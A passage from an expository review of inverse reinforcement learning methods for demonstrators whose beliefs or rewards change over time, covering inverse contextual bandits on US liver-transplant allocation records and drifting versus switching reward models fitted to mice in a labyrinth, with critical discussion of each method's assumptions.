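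They measured belief error again with simulated demonstrators who valued the squares of age, clotting time and the weight difference between donor and patient, while every method wrongly assumed linear effects. B-ICB had the lowest error for the Sampling, Optimistic and Greedy learners, at 0.16 to 0.18, against 0.21 to 0.25 for a fixed reward. NB-ICB was best for the Stepping, Linear and Regressing learners. The fixed reward was best for the Stationary demonstrator, with an error of 0.125 against 0.188 for B-ICB and 0.278 for NB-ICB. For the Linear learner, the fixed reward and B-ICB both did worse than guessing equal weights, while NB-ICB did much better. Treating every decision separately gave errors above 1.1 for all seven demonstrators, about two to four times the error from guessing equal weights.

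B-ICB does better when the demonstrator learns by Bayes' rule, even if the observer is wrong about how it explores, and NB-ICB does better when the demonstrator changes for some other reason. B-ICB had one advantage in this comparison, because it used the same values of $\beta$ and the noise variance as the simulation. An observer of real clinicians would have to guess both.

### Recovering the true weights

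In the two-feature tests, B-ICB inferred the learner's true reward more accurately than methods that infer only that reward, and T-REX failed completely. T-REX treats later choices as better, but a learner in a bandit does not control which options it is offered. Clinicians may choose better every year while their patients get sicker, so that their later choices have lower rewards than their early ones. If a learner's actions affected future states, it could reach better situations as it improved, and the order of its behaviour would be more informative.

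Soft policy improvement doesn't suit the problem either. Hüyük and colleagues point out that in a contextual bandit, it implies only that the learner becomes less random over time. That doesn't describe a clinician who confidently favours the wrong patients and gradually changes her mind. The compared methods were designed for other problems, so their failure here isn't evidence against using them for those problems.

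### Sudden changes of policy

A smoothness prior should have trouble with abrupt changes, so Hüyük and colleagues simulated two. Their simulated clinicians first allocate livers only by waiting time. A third of the way through 2,500 decisions, they switch to a score based on three blood tests, and after two thirds they switch back to waiting time.

| Method | Belief error |
|---|---|
| One fixed reward | 1.158 ± 0.041 |
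| 5 windows | 0.591 ± 0.025 |
| 10 windows | 0.422 ± 0.026 |
| Every decision separately | 1.661 ± 0.006 |
| 5 segments, boundaries fitted | 0.310 ± 0.032 |
| 10 segments, boundaries fitted | 0.369 ± 0.060 |
| NB-ICB | 0.308 ± 0.024 |

The fixed reward, which did well against gradual learners, fails badly here. Hüyük and colleagues describe NB-ICB as more accurate than the change-point methods, but its lead over change-point IRL with five segments is 0.002, less than a tenth of the spread between runs. Change-point IRL might have been more accurate with three segments, the number of regimes in the simulation, but it had to use five or ten. NB-ICB does have a practical advantage, because the observer needn't choose a number of segments.

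### What the liver records showed

Hüyük and colleagues then applied NB-ICB to the records of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which cover patients in the United States who registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. They excluded children, anyone who never received a transplant, and anyone with missing data, which left 31,059 of the 308,912 patients. They sampled 2,500 donor livers from these records and compared each recipient with two other patients who were on the waiting list when the liver arrived.

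The eight features were blood-type mismatch, age, dialysis, life support, the difference in body weight and three blood tests. The tests were creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots; and bilirubin, a pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear. A feature's importance was the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all eight weights.

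INR and creatinine were the least important features in 2000. They gained importance over the following years, lost some of it towards the end of the decade, and rose again after 2015. NB-ICB had no information about changes in policy, but the history of liver allocation offers an explanation for each movement. In 2002 the United States introduced the MELD score, which ranks patients by

$$9.57\ln(\text{creatinine})+11.2\ln(\text{INR})+3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}),$$

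apart from a constant. Doubling a patient's INR adds 7.8 points, doubling creatinine adds 6.6 and doubling bilirubin adds 2.6. Hospitals then made increasing use of exceptions, which gave extra points to patients with conditions such as liver cancer that the blood tests don't reflect. This would have made the tests less decisive. In 2015 a new rule capped the exception points, and the tests became more important again.

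Bilirubin fits less well because its importance didn't increase until 2008, six years after MELD was introduced. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its small weight in the score mattered little until patients on the list became much sicker.

They came up with that explanation after seeing the result, which is a kind of reasoning they warn against. They think an observer should have a hypothesis about when behaviour changed before running the analysis, and that searching for trends to explain afterwards isn't a valid use of the method. The introduction of MELD would meet this standard, since anyone who knew of it would have predicted a rise in INR and creatinine after 2002. The explanation for bilirubin is a hypothesis for someone else to test, perhaps by comparing regions where patients became sicker at different times.

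The measure of importance has the advantage of not changing when clinicians apply the same priorities more consistently. Under the Boltzmann rule, greater consistency would make all the weights appear to grow in proportion, and dividing by their sum cancels this out. But the division also makes each feature's importance depend on the weights of the other features. If three features have weights of 2, 1 and 1, the first has an importance of 50 per cent. If the other two weights fall to 0.5, its importance rises to 67 per cent, although clinicians care about it as much as before. Taking absolute values also removes each weight's sign, so a graph of importance doesn't show whether clinicians favoured patients with a high INR or avoided them.

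A more serious omission is waiting time. Hüyük and colleagues note that it was the dominant factor in allocation before MELD, and they include it in their simulation of sudden changes, but it isn't one of the eight features in the analysis of real records. The importances for 2000 therefore describe how clinicians weighed factors that may all have been secondary. If patients who had waited longer also tended to be older, some of the apparent importance of age is due to waiting time.

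### Whether the weights are beliefs

Nobody recorded what the clinicians believed, so there is no direct way to check the trajectory. Its agreement with policy changes is good evidence that NB-ICB can detect when practice changed, but much weaker evidence about beliefs. Clinicians who followed the MELD score because the rules required it would produce the same record as clinicians who had learned that blood tests predict survival. In the notation of the first section, the estimated sequence of weights could be $b_t$ or $w_t$. The demonstrator here is also the whole American transplant system. If hospitals that rely heavily on INR carried out a growing share of transplants, the weight on INR would rise without any clinician changing her mind. Hüyük and colleagues accept that their method gives one possible account of how decision-makers effectively behave and doesn't recover their actual intentions.

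If clinicians were learning from experience, their weights should shift after unexpected deaths and recoveries, so patients' outcomes could provide evidence of learning. Hüyük and colleagues considered using survival as the reward but decided against it because they would have had to assume how much a death or a survival changes beliefs. They also argue that the scores used in practice depend on features known at the time of the decision. Both reasons make sense for describing practice, but they leave open whether practice changed through learning.

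The assumption that choices have no lasting effects is doubtful for transplants too. Earlier allocations hardly affect the supply of livers, as Hüyük and colleagues point out in defence of the assumption, but they do affect the waiting list. A patient passed over today will be a candidate again tomorrow, and may be sicker by then. Clinicians who give a liver to a stable patient might expect a better match for the sickest one within days, but anyone using a model without consequences would conclude that they cared little about urgency. Extending the method to such decisions would mean inferring what the learner believed about the consequences of its actions as well as about their rewards.

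The results also depend on the prior. Hüyük and colleagues set the variance of each step to 0.00005, where a step is one decision. With 2,500 decisions over 25 years, or about 100 a year, this implies that a weight typically changes by 0.07 in a year. If they had sampled 25,000 decisions from the same clinicians and period and kept the same setting, the typical change would have been 0.22 a year. An observer who wants the prior to describe how quickly medical practice changes should set the variance per year and divide it among that year's decisions.

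The Wiener process also starts from zero, so at these settings the prior standard deviation of each weight at the first decision is only 0.007. With $\beta=20$, a weight of that size splits the learner's choices 54 to 46 between two patients who differ by 1 in that feature. The prior therefore describes clinicians who begin with almost no preferences, which is reasonable for a program that has just started learning but not for transplant surgeons in 1995. Later choices soon outweigh this assumption, but an observer should either distrust any trend in the first few dozen decisions or add a constant kernel.

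### Other ways to follow a learner in context

Some later methods are simpler because they have a narrower aim. *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* proposes discarding the learner's early choices and imitating the rest. The difficulty is deciding how many to discard. For the learner described earlier, which moved from 50/50 to 90/10 after 100 choices, discarding those 100 from a record of 2,000 corrects the estimated reward gap from 1.99 to 2.20, with a standard error of 0.08. Discarding the first 1,900 raises the standard error to 0.33. The paper derives a bound on the loss from predicted decisions that reflects this tradeoff, and proves that the loss can shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. The approach suits an observer who wants to act as the experienced learner would, but not a historian who wants to understand the early choices.

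*IBCB* (2024) keeps the early choices but considers learners that update their policy only after each batch of decisions. It infers the learner's parameters by solving a quadratic program, without sampling the unseen rewards, and covers both deterministic and randomised policies. In one test of how well each method fitted new batches of choices, IBCB scored about 0.84 and Bayesian IRL about 0.82, on a scale where the bandit algorithm SBUCB scores 1. The difference is smaller than the spread of IBCB's results. Solving a quadratic program is much simpler than B-ICB's repeated sampling, so IBCB may be attractive for long records even if it is only slightly more accurate.

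In *Inverse Online Learning* (2022), Chan, Curth and van der Schaar instead try to learn the update rule itself. They argue that people may be imperfect both in how they choose and in how they respond to new information. A surgeon who loses a patient might refuse similar organs for months, a much stronger reaction than Bayes' rule would justify. B-ICB can't represent this, and NB-ICB could only record that her weights had changed. Their method uses a deep state-space model, a neural network whose hidden state represents the demonstrator's memory. The network learns from the record how each new experience changes the memory and how the memory affects the next choice, so the observer doesn't have to specify either.

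They connect this to potential outcomes, a statistical framework that describes each decision by what would happen under every option, although only one result occurs. Their case study is the decision to accept or decline a liver offered for a particular patient. A clinician who declines livers from older donors never finds out how well those livers would have worked in her patients, so if she is too cautious, she can't learn that from her own experience. An observer judging whether she responded sensibly to the evidence must consider which outcomes she could see.

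## Rewards that drift and rewards that switch

Nobody could tell from the liver records whether clinicians had changed their beliefs or their priorities. For some demonstrators, a change in reward is the more natural explanation. A mouse that has just drunk, for example, wants water less than it did a minute earlier, although it has learned nothing new about water.

Much of the work on changing rewards uses one experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, who let two groups of ten mice roam a maze in the dark for seven hours. The maze has 127 nodes, and at each node a mouse can stay, go left, go right or turn back. One group was thirsty and could drink from a port at a dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group was not thirsty and had no port. Even the thirsty mice spent time exploring, so water was not their only goal.

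### Fixed goals with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that an animal has a few fixed goals whose importance changes gradually. A goal map $u_k$ assigns a reward to every state. One map might reward only the water port, and another only the entrance, where the mouse's home is. The reward at step $t$ is a weighted sum of the maps:

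$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad w_{k,t}=w_{k,t-1}+\epsilon_{k,t},\qquad \epsilon_{k,t}\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The weights follow the same kind of random walk as the clinicians' beliefs in NB-ICB, but here the observer has to infer the maps as well as the weights. Using only a few maps keeps the number of estimates manageable. With 127 nodes, 20 time steps and two maps, the observer estimates 294 numbers, compared with 2,540 for a separate reward at every node and step.

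At each step the animal follows the Boltzmann rule. The model needs no separate $\beta$, because larger weights already make the choices more consistent. It computes the values $Q_t$ as though the current reward would last forever, so a thirsty mouse plans as if it will always be thirsty. All the switching models described below make the same assumption. If a mouse instead expected to get tired, it might explore only near the entrance, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it likes those nodes.

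The observer looks for the maps and weights that maximise

$$\sum_i\sum_t \log \pi_t(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})\;-\;\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2\;-\;\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k\sum_t (w_{k,t}-w_{k,t-1})^2,$$

where $i$ counts the trajectories and $w_{k,0}=0$. The second term discourages large rewards, and the third discourages rapid change. The fit alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and improve the maps by gradient ascent.
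2. Recompute the policies, hold the maps fixed and improve the weights in the same way.

Ashwood and colleagues start from random maps and weights and repeat these steps until the estimates settle. They choose $K$, $\sigma$, $\lambda$ and the discount factor to maximise the likelihood of held-out trajectories. Fitting about 4,000 decisions in the maze took 20 minutes on a laptop.

The third term penalises sudden changes. With $\sigma=0.1$, the penalty is 50 log units for a weight that jumps by 1 in a single step, but only 5 for one that rises by 0.1 in each of ten steps. The best fit will therefore show a switch as a gradual change unless the behaviour around it is very clear.

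Different sets of maps can give the same reward. The observer can double a map and halve its weights, or mix maps and adjust their weights, without changing the reward. For example, a water map with weight 2 and a home map with weight 1 give the same reward as a map that rewards both places, with weight 1.5, plus a map that rewards water and penalises home, with weight 0.5. After rescaling, the two descriptions can also have the same penalties. The observer can therefore be more confident about how the total reward changed than about which separate motives produced it.

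All trajectories share one set of weights, so the model describes what a typical mouse wants after a given number of seconds in the maze. It can't represent one mouse losing interest in water after five seconds and another after fifteen. It therefore needs many trajectories with similar timing, over a hundred according to Ashwood and colleagues. In a simulated grid with a water goal and a home goal, they recovered the maps and weights accurately from 160 such trajectories.

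### Switching between reward functions

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) replace the drifting weights with $K$ separate reward functions, only one of which applies at a time. They call their method hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL). A hidden variable $z_t$ identifies the reward function that applies at step $t$. It follows a Markov chain, in which $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the probability that function $j$ applies next if function $i$ applies now. If the probability of staying with the same function is 0.9, that function applies for ten steps on average before a switch.

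The observer knows neither the reward functions nor which one applies at each step, but knowing either would let it infer the other. It therefore uses expectation–maximisation, alternating between working out which reward best explains each stretch of behaviour and fitting each reward separately.

To infer which function applied at each step, the observer makes one pass forwards through the record and one pass backwards:

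$$f_t(j)=\pi_j(a_t|s_t)\sum_i f_{t-1}(i)\,\Lambda_{ij},\qquad g_t(i)=\sum_j \Lambda_{ij}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})\,g_{t+1}(j).$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the Boltzmann policy for reward function $j$. The forward term $f_t(j)$ is the joint probability of the choices up to step $t$ and of function $j$ applying at that step. The backward term $g_t(i)$ is the probability of all later choices if function $i$ applies at step $t$. Given the whole record, the probability that function $i$ applies at step $t$ is proportional to $f_t(i)\,g_t(i)$.

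For example, at each junction in a simple maze, one turn leads towards water and the other towards home. A mouse turns towards water 90 per cent of the time under the water reward and 10 per cent of the time under the home reward. The two rewards are equally likely at the start, and the mouse has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the same reward from one turn to the next. It turns towards water, then home, then water again. Based on the second turn alone, the probability that the water reward applied at that turn is 10 per cent. Including the first turn raises it to 34 per cent, and including the third raises it to 70 per cent, so the observer concludes that the turn towards home was probably noise. If the third turn had also been towards home, the probability would have been 10 per cent.

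The observer then updates the chain and the rewards. The new transition probabilities are the expected frequencies of each transition. The observer refits each reward function to all the choices, weighting each choice by the probability that the function applied to it. In the example, the three turns have weights of 0.84, 0.70 and 0.84 for the water reward. Turns towards water make up 71 per cent of the total weight, so if nothing later depends on the turns, the estimated reward gap falls from 2.20 to 0.88. The observer then repeats the forward and backward passes with the new rewards.

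HIQL updates the rewards by converting choice frequencies into log-probabilities and solving a set of linear equations, so it doesn't have to plan again for every candidate reward. If the environment's transition probabilities are unknown, it can estimate the rewards from samples. Expectation–maximisation may still converge to a poor solution, so Zhu and colleagues run it from ten random starting points.

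Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to nine thirsty mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The experimenters moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. HIQL inferred three reward functions. Under "exploitation", mice stayed after a success and switched after an error, and 86 per cent of their choices were correct. Under "disengaged", they chose at random after errors and were correct 64 per cent of the time. Under "exploration", they switched spouts regardless of the previous outcome and were correct 56 per cent of the time. Exploration appeared mainly in the first few trials after the water moved. The mice may have wanted water throughout and been working out where it was. If so, HIQL modelled a change in belief as a change in reward.

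### Switches that depend on history

In HIQL's Markov chain, a mouse that has just drunk is no more likely to change goals than one that has been searching for a minute. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a model called SWIRL, in which the probability of a switch depends on where the animal is, $P(z_{t+1}|z_t,s_t)$, and the reward can depend on where it has just been, $r_z(s_t,s_{t-1})$. The inference is the same as before, except that each state is now a pair of locations.

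Ke and colleagues tested four versions of the model on a simulated grid where a port gives water only once per visit, so reaching the port is rewarding but staying there isn't. Only the versions whose switches depended on location reliably identified when the animal was seeking water and when it was going home. Of these, only the one that also had history-dependent rewards recovered the rewards accurately. Without history-dependent rewards, the observer has to assume a change of goal to explain why the animal leaves the port.

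Sheng and colleagues object that longer histories quickly become unmanageable. Two steps of history in the labyrinth give 127² = 16,129 pairs of nodes. The objection is weaker for the labyrinth than for most environments, because each node offers only four moves, so at most 508 of those pairs can occur. But a short history can't capture something that builds up over hundreds of steps, such as fatigue, and an animal's goal may depend on it.

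Their model, PRISM, learns which parts of the history matter. A recurrent neural network reads the states and actions in order, updates an internal memory and outputs a weight $h_t(k)$ for each reward function. The probability that function $k$ applies is then

$$P(z_t=k)\;\propto\; h_t(k)\,\pi_k(a_t|s_t).$$

The observer alternates between computing these probabilities, training the network to predict them, and refitting the rewards. There is no backward pass, so the third turn in the example above would not change the observer's view of the second if the default network is used. The network can also switch too readily, and in the labyrinth Sheng and colleagues add penalties for rapid changes in its output.

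One test of PRISM used a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. Each time the agent hits a barrier, its probability of giving up and going home rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90 per cent. PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood and recovered both of the agent's policies best. HIQL came close in likelihood despite having no memory of earlier barriers, but it recovered the giving-up policy less well. A model can therefore predict choices well without correctly representing what causes a switch.

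### Inferring the number of goals

All these models require the observer to choose $K$. Michini and How avoided this in 2012 by extending Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method with a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of subgoals. Each choice belongs to an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of choices already assigned to it, or to a new one with probability proportional to a constant. If the constant is 1 and the observer has assigned nine choices to water and one to home, the next choice belongs to water with probability 9/11, and to home or a new subgoal with probability 1/11 each. With this constant, before considering what the animal did, the observer would expect about 6 subgoals in 200 choices and 12 in 119,000.

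This prior ignores the order of the choices. Even when a mouse has just started home, the prior makes water its most likely next goal. Zhu and colleagues point out that such models often produce redundant goals and switch rapidly among them. Surana and Srivastava addressed this in 2014 by combining a related prior with a hidden Markov chain that gives extra probability to staying with the current goal. The observer can then infer the number of goals and when each applied, but this takes a lot of computation even for moderately large problems.

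Zhu and colleagues prefer to set the number of goals, $K$, by hand so that researchers can decide how finely to divide behaviour. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the behaviour, but $K$ is then partly the researcher's choice and not a discovery about the animal.

### What the models found in the labyrinth

The four models did not all use the same data. Each group of ten mice made more than a thousand trips into the maze. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select trips that followed similar paths, keeping 200 from the thirsty group and 207 from the other. This also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, when it was still learning the maze. Zhu and colleagues used the same selected trips, which were about 20 steps long. Ke and colleagues instead cut the thirsty group's raw record into 238 stretches of 500 steps, and Sheng and colleagues did the same.

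| Model | Data for the thirsty group | Maps or reward functions | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | 200 selected trips | 2: water, home | Held-out likelihood levelled off |
| HIQL | 200 selected trips | 2: water, home | Lowest Bayesian information criterion |
| SWIRL | 238 stretches of 500 steps | 3: water, home, explore | Best fit among 2 to 5 |
| PRISM | 238 stretches of 500 steps | 3: water, home, explore | Likelihood levelled off from 4; comparison with SWIRL |

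The models recover the same main goals without being given the locations of the water or the entrance. In dynamic IRL, the water port was the most rewarding place at the start of a trip, and home overtook it after about six seconds. When Ashwood and colleagues allowed a third map, it duplicated the water map. The other two models also have an explore function, probably because of the data more than the method, since selecting similar short trips removes much of the wandering found in longer stretches.

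For the mice that weren't thirsty, Ashwood and colleagues recovered a home map and what they call an explore map. The explore map rewards many nodes, most of all one near the entrance, and strongly penalises the entrance itself. It could equally describe a wish to leave home, which is hard to tell apart from a wish to explore when every trip starts at the same place. HIQL also inferred an exploring reward and a home reward for this group, but its exploring reward was more likely to switch to the home reward at the next step than to continue. Each exploring period would therefore last less than two steps on average, which is very short for a motive to explore a maze.

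SWIRL gives the most detailed account of the rewards at the port. The water reward is high for reaching the port, wherever the mouse came from. The explore reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. This fits the rule that the mouse can't drink again for 90 seconds. Both of SWIRL's additions improved the held-out likelihood. Longer histories of three and four locations improved it further but hardly changed the inferred goals.

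Making rewards depend on history doesn't help with every kind of behaviour. Ke and colleagues also fitted SWIRL to records of mice moving freely in an empty arena, with each state representing a type of movement such as sniffing or grooming. Making the switches depend on the current movement helped, but making the rewards depend on the previous movement lowered the held-out likelihood. They suggest this was because they had merged repeated movements, so one step could represent very different lengths of time.

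PRISM had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 in the labyrinth, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages of natural logarithms per step, PRISM gave a typical move a probability of 52 per cent and SWIRL gave it 48 per cent. However, the comparison may favour PRISM, because its network takes the current action as an input before choosing the weights. For example, a mouse might turn left or right at random, while the model has one reward function under which it would always turn left and another under which it would always turn right. Given the turn, the network could put all its weight on the matching function, and the model would appear to predict every turn perfectly. If the reported likelihood uses these weights, some of PRISM's lead may come from using the action it is supposed to predict.

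The same problem could make extra reward functions look useful. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, PRISM's log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two functions to −0.82 with six and had not levelled off. Sheng and colleagues present results for four functions, which correspond to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. With five or more, the regimes became too short to interpret.

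### Whether motivation changes in steps

Zhu and colleagues found that HIQL predicted held-out choices in the labyrinth better than dynamic IRL in both groups. Adding a second reward function improved HIQL much more than adding a second map improved dynamic IRL. They conclude that a step function probably describes changes in motivation better than a smooth one. They also cite earlier work led by Ashwood, in which mice alternated between discrete strategies in a perceptual task.

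The two methods differ in more than how the reward changes over time. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated grid, HIQL did better even when each method had only one reward function or map, so there was nothing to switch between. They attribute this to a better way of solving for the reward. Another likely reason is that HIQL gives a separate reward to each action at each node, which makes 508 numbers in the labyrinth, while a goal map has only 127. As the first section explained, a reward on states and actions can reproduce any policy exactly, unlike a reward on states alone. HIQL still scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, when there were two or more functions, so the extra parameters are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

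The choice of runs also inflates HIQL's score. Zhu and colleagues kept whichever of ten runs had the highest likelihood on the test data, and the best of ten normally distributed scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. They ran dynamic IRL with the settings that Ashwood and colleagues had published, which were also chosen to maximise held-out likelihood. Neither score therefore reliably measures how well its method would predict new trips.

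The most important difference is that HIQL can place a switch at a different step in each trip, while dynamic IRL uses the same sequence of weights for every trip. If every mouse switches suddenly from seeking water to going home, but at a time anywhere between the first and twentieth step, the average preference for water will decline smoothly. Dynamic IRL will reproduce that average but predict the individual trips badly. It would predict them just as badly if each mouse's motivation changed gradually but at its own pace.

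This could also explain a result that Zhu and colleagues take as evidence against smooth models. In their simulated grid, an agent that hit a barrier sometimes gave up its goal and went home. They increased $\sigma$ a thousandfold so that dynamic IRL could follow sudden changes, yet its predictions barely improved when it had plenty of data. But the agents hit barriers at different times, and a larger $\sigma$ lets the shared weights jump only at the same time for all agents.

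Consecutive choices can reveal whether mice change at different times. Suppose that at some moment, half the turns in a group of trips lead towards water and half towards home. If every mouse wants both equally, two consecutive turns in the same trip will agree 50 per cent of the time. If half the mice have the water reward and half the home reward, and each follows its goal 90 per cent of the time, consecutive turns will agree 82 per cent of the time. In the second case, the observer would know that the mice want different things at that moment, but not whether each of them changed suddenly. Finding that out would take many choices from the same mouse during the change, and a trip of 20 steps includes very few.

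The 500-step stretches contain many more choices, but they also haven't settled whether rewards drift or switch. Ke and colleagues compared switching models with one another and with a fixed reward, but left out dynamic IRL because it needs trajectories with similar timing. They found that HIQL's switching model produced many rapid changes of goal, including water-seeking regimes in which the mouse never reached the port. These mostly disappeared when both the switches and the rewards could depend on location and history. Some of the switches that a simple switching model finds therefore result from leaving out history.

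A fairer test would use the same rewards and the same method of solving for them in both kinds of model, allow each trajectory its own timing, and compute the final score on new data. Until someone runs that test, the labyrinth data are good evidence that the mice had more than one goal and that trips differ in their timing, but only weak evidence that motivation changes in steps.

### Shared components of changing rewards

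In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue against dividing behaviour into discrete pieces, although several of them also worked on SWIRL. A mouse can sniff while it walks, and grooming its side combines a grooming movement with a turn. A model that assigns one label to each moment can't represent such mixtures, and it creates sharp boundaries in movements that change gradually.

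Their method learns a set of features $\phi(s,a)$, called motifs, from where actions lead. It factorises the transition probabilities as

$$P(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\mu(s')\,q(s'),$$

where $q$ is a distribution over states and $\mu$ is another learned set of features. If the reward is a weighted sum of the motifs, then so are the $Q$-values, because the value of an action depends on its reward and on where it leads. The observer fits the weights $u_t$ of the $Q$-values to the choices and allows them to change over time or between tasks. It then recovers the reward weights by subtracting the part that comes from later states:

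$$w_t=u_t-\gamma\sum_{s'}V_t(s')\,\mu(s')\,q(s').$$

Wang and colleagues checked this on a grid with nine tasks, each of which rewarded moves towards a different location. They compared maps of the recovered and true rewards, and found that about seven components accounted for nearly all the variation in the motifs. The comparison tests whether different rewards can share components, but not whether an animal moves between rewards gradually, because the nine tasks were separate from the start.

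The method also restricts the reward. In a maze without chance events, two moves that lead to the same node have the same transition probabilities. If the factorisation is exact and has no redundant features, they also have the same motifs and so must have the same reward. The observer therefore couldn't infer that a mouse prefers reaching the port from one side.

Wang and colleagues assume that mice in a maze switch between strategies, each with its own reward function, but they use smoothly changing weights for the positions and speeds of body parts. Movement can be smooth even when goals change suddenly, since a mouse that abruptly decides to go home still has to turn round. The better description may therefore depend on whether the observer is studying movements or goals.

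### Choosing between drift and switching

Before choosing a drifting or switching reward, the observer should check whether it can record the cause of the change and include it in the state, as with the taxi driver's shift. If the state includes how long ago a mouse last drank, a fixed reward may explain both why the mouse approaches the port and why it leaves.

If the cause of the change is hidden, a drifting reward suits gradual causes, such as fatigue, and records with many trials that share the same timing. A switching reward suits sudden causes, such as finishing a task or receiving a new instruction, especially if they happen at different times in each record. When both are plausible, the observer can fit both models and compare them on held-out data, provided the models differ only in how the reward changes.

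The fitted model may also show signs that the choice was wrong. If a drifting model has blurred a switch, the estimated weights start to move before the event that caused the change and keep moving after it, as in the earlier three-week example. The model's predictions will be worst just before and just after the event, and good elsewhere. If allowing faster change doesn't improve the predictions, the observer should check whether several records with different timing share one set of weights.

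A switching model fitted to a drifting reward approximates the drift with a series of steps. The regimes follow one another in a fixed order, the animal rarely returns to an earlier one, and each reward function lies between its neighbours. The number of regimes also grows with the amount of data. If a reward gap drifts steadily from −2.20 to 2.20, an observer who uses the Bayesian information criterion and counts one parameter per regime will choose about three regimes when the drift takes 200 choices and about eleven when it takes 20,000. If the demonstrator really switches between two rewards, more data would make the boundaries clearer without adding reward functions.

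Many short regimes that alternate between the same few rewards suggest a different mistake. The reward or the switches may depend on history that the model leaves out, as they did at the water port, or the model may be treating ordinary noise as changes of goal. Penalizing switches lengthens the regimes in either case, so longer regimes don't prove that the cause has been fixed. If the cause is missing history, adding it should also improve predictions on held-out data, whereas a penalty that only hides the problem may not.

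## What is lost when the structure of the reward is ignored

Drifting and switching models both restrict how a reward can change. A model with a separate reward function for every step avoids these restrictions, but it can fit any behaviour perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

### A separate reward for every step

Suppose the demonstrator acts for $T$ steps, knows in advance how its reward will change, and gets the usual bonus for random choice, with $\beta = 1$. Cao and colleagues show that for any sequence of policies, and for any functions $V_t$ of the state, the rewards

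$$r_t(s,a)=\ln\pi_t(a|s)+V_t(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

produce exactly those policies. $V_t(s)$ is the value of state $s$ at step $t$. If nothing follows the last step, $V_T$ is zero, but the observer can choose all the other values freely.

If the reward can change at every step, a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 800 unknown rewards. The policies supply 600 numbers, three for each state and step, which leaves 200 unknowns free. If the reward is constant, only 40 unknowns have to fit the same 600 numbers. Most sequences of policies therefore fit no constant reward, so when the observed sequence does fit one, that is evidence that the reward is constant.

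For example, a walker chooses twice between staying where she is and moving between a café and the street. At her first choice she picks the café 73 per cent of the time, wherever she starts. At her second she chooses at random. Let $\gamma = 1$. Nothing follows the second choice, so if her reward is constant, staying and moving must give the same reward within each place. The first choice then shows that a step in the café gives $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ more reward than a step in the street. If at her first choice she had stayed in the café 73 per cent of the time but moved there from the street only 60 per cent of the time, no constant reward would have explained her behaviour.

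If her reward can differ between the two steps, the observer learns much less. She may like the café, or she may hate it and receive a large one-off reward for choosing it at the first step. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward that stays the same over a finite horizon can be identified up to an added constant if the demonstrator can reach every state and the possible courses of action divide time among the states in sufficiently different ways. But the observer needs many runs, because each run shows the policy at a given step only once.

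Estimating every step separately also wastes data. Suppose an observer has 1,000 runs, spread evenly over the 10 states, and the demonstrator picks the four actions about equally often. Each state then provides 100 choices per step, and the estimated log odds between two actions have a standard error of 0.28. Pooling 20 steps would reduce that error to 0.06 if the choices had no later consequences. Separate estimation was the worst method in the simulated liver allocations because there, too, it had too little data per decision.

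### Copying without explaining

If the observer sets all the free values to zero, the reward is $\ln\pi_t(a|s)$. As with a fixed policy, this reward only restates the behaviour, so inferring it amounts to behavioural cloning. A clone can predict the demonstrator well as long as the environment stays the same, but it doesn't explain the behaviour.

Suppose the café closes, so that a walker who tries the door ends up back in the street. Trying the door and staying put now have the same result, so under the constant reward she should choose between them at random. Under the reward with zero values, she will go on trying the door 73 per cent of the time. Other values of $V_t$ give predictions ranging from almost never to almost always, and her past behaviour fits them all equally well.

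Economists similarly distinguish reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, from structural models, which are used to infer preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour reveals little about what a lower tax would do. A team of economists instead inferred Danes' preferences about cars and simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax made most people better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results are predictions, and they depend on preferences staying the same when the tax changes.

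A long list of unrestricted rewards is also hard to interpret. A biologist can question or test the explanation that the mouse wanted water until step 12 and then wanted to go home, but cannot do the same with 800 numbers that include 200 arbitrary choices.

### The fewest switches

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay choose the simplest of the rewards that fit. Their first method defines the simplest as the one that switches least often. Problems of this kind are usually hard to solve exactly, but here a greedy algorithm works:

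1. Start from the last step and find the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain.
2. Keep the state values at the start of that stretch, and find the longest stretch before it that a single reward function can explain.
3. Repeat until the first step.

The algorithm checks a stretch by solving a set of linear equations. It finds each boundary by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions, so a record of 1,000 steps takes about 10 checks per switch.

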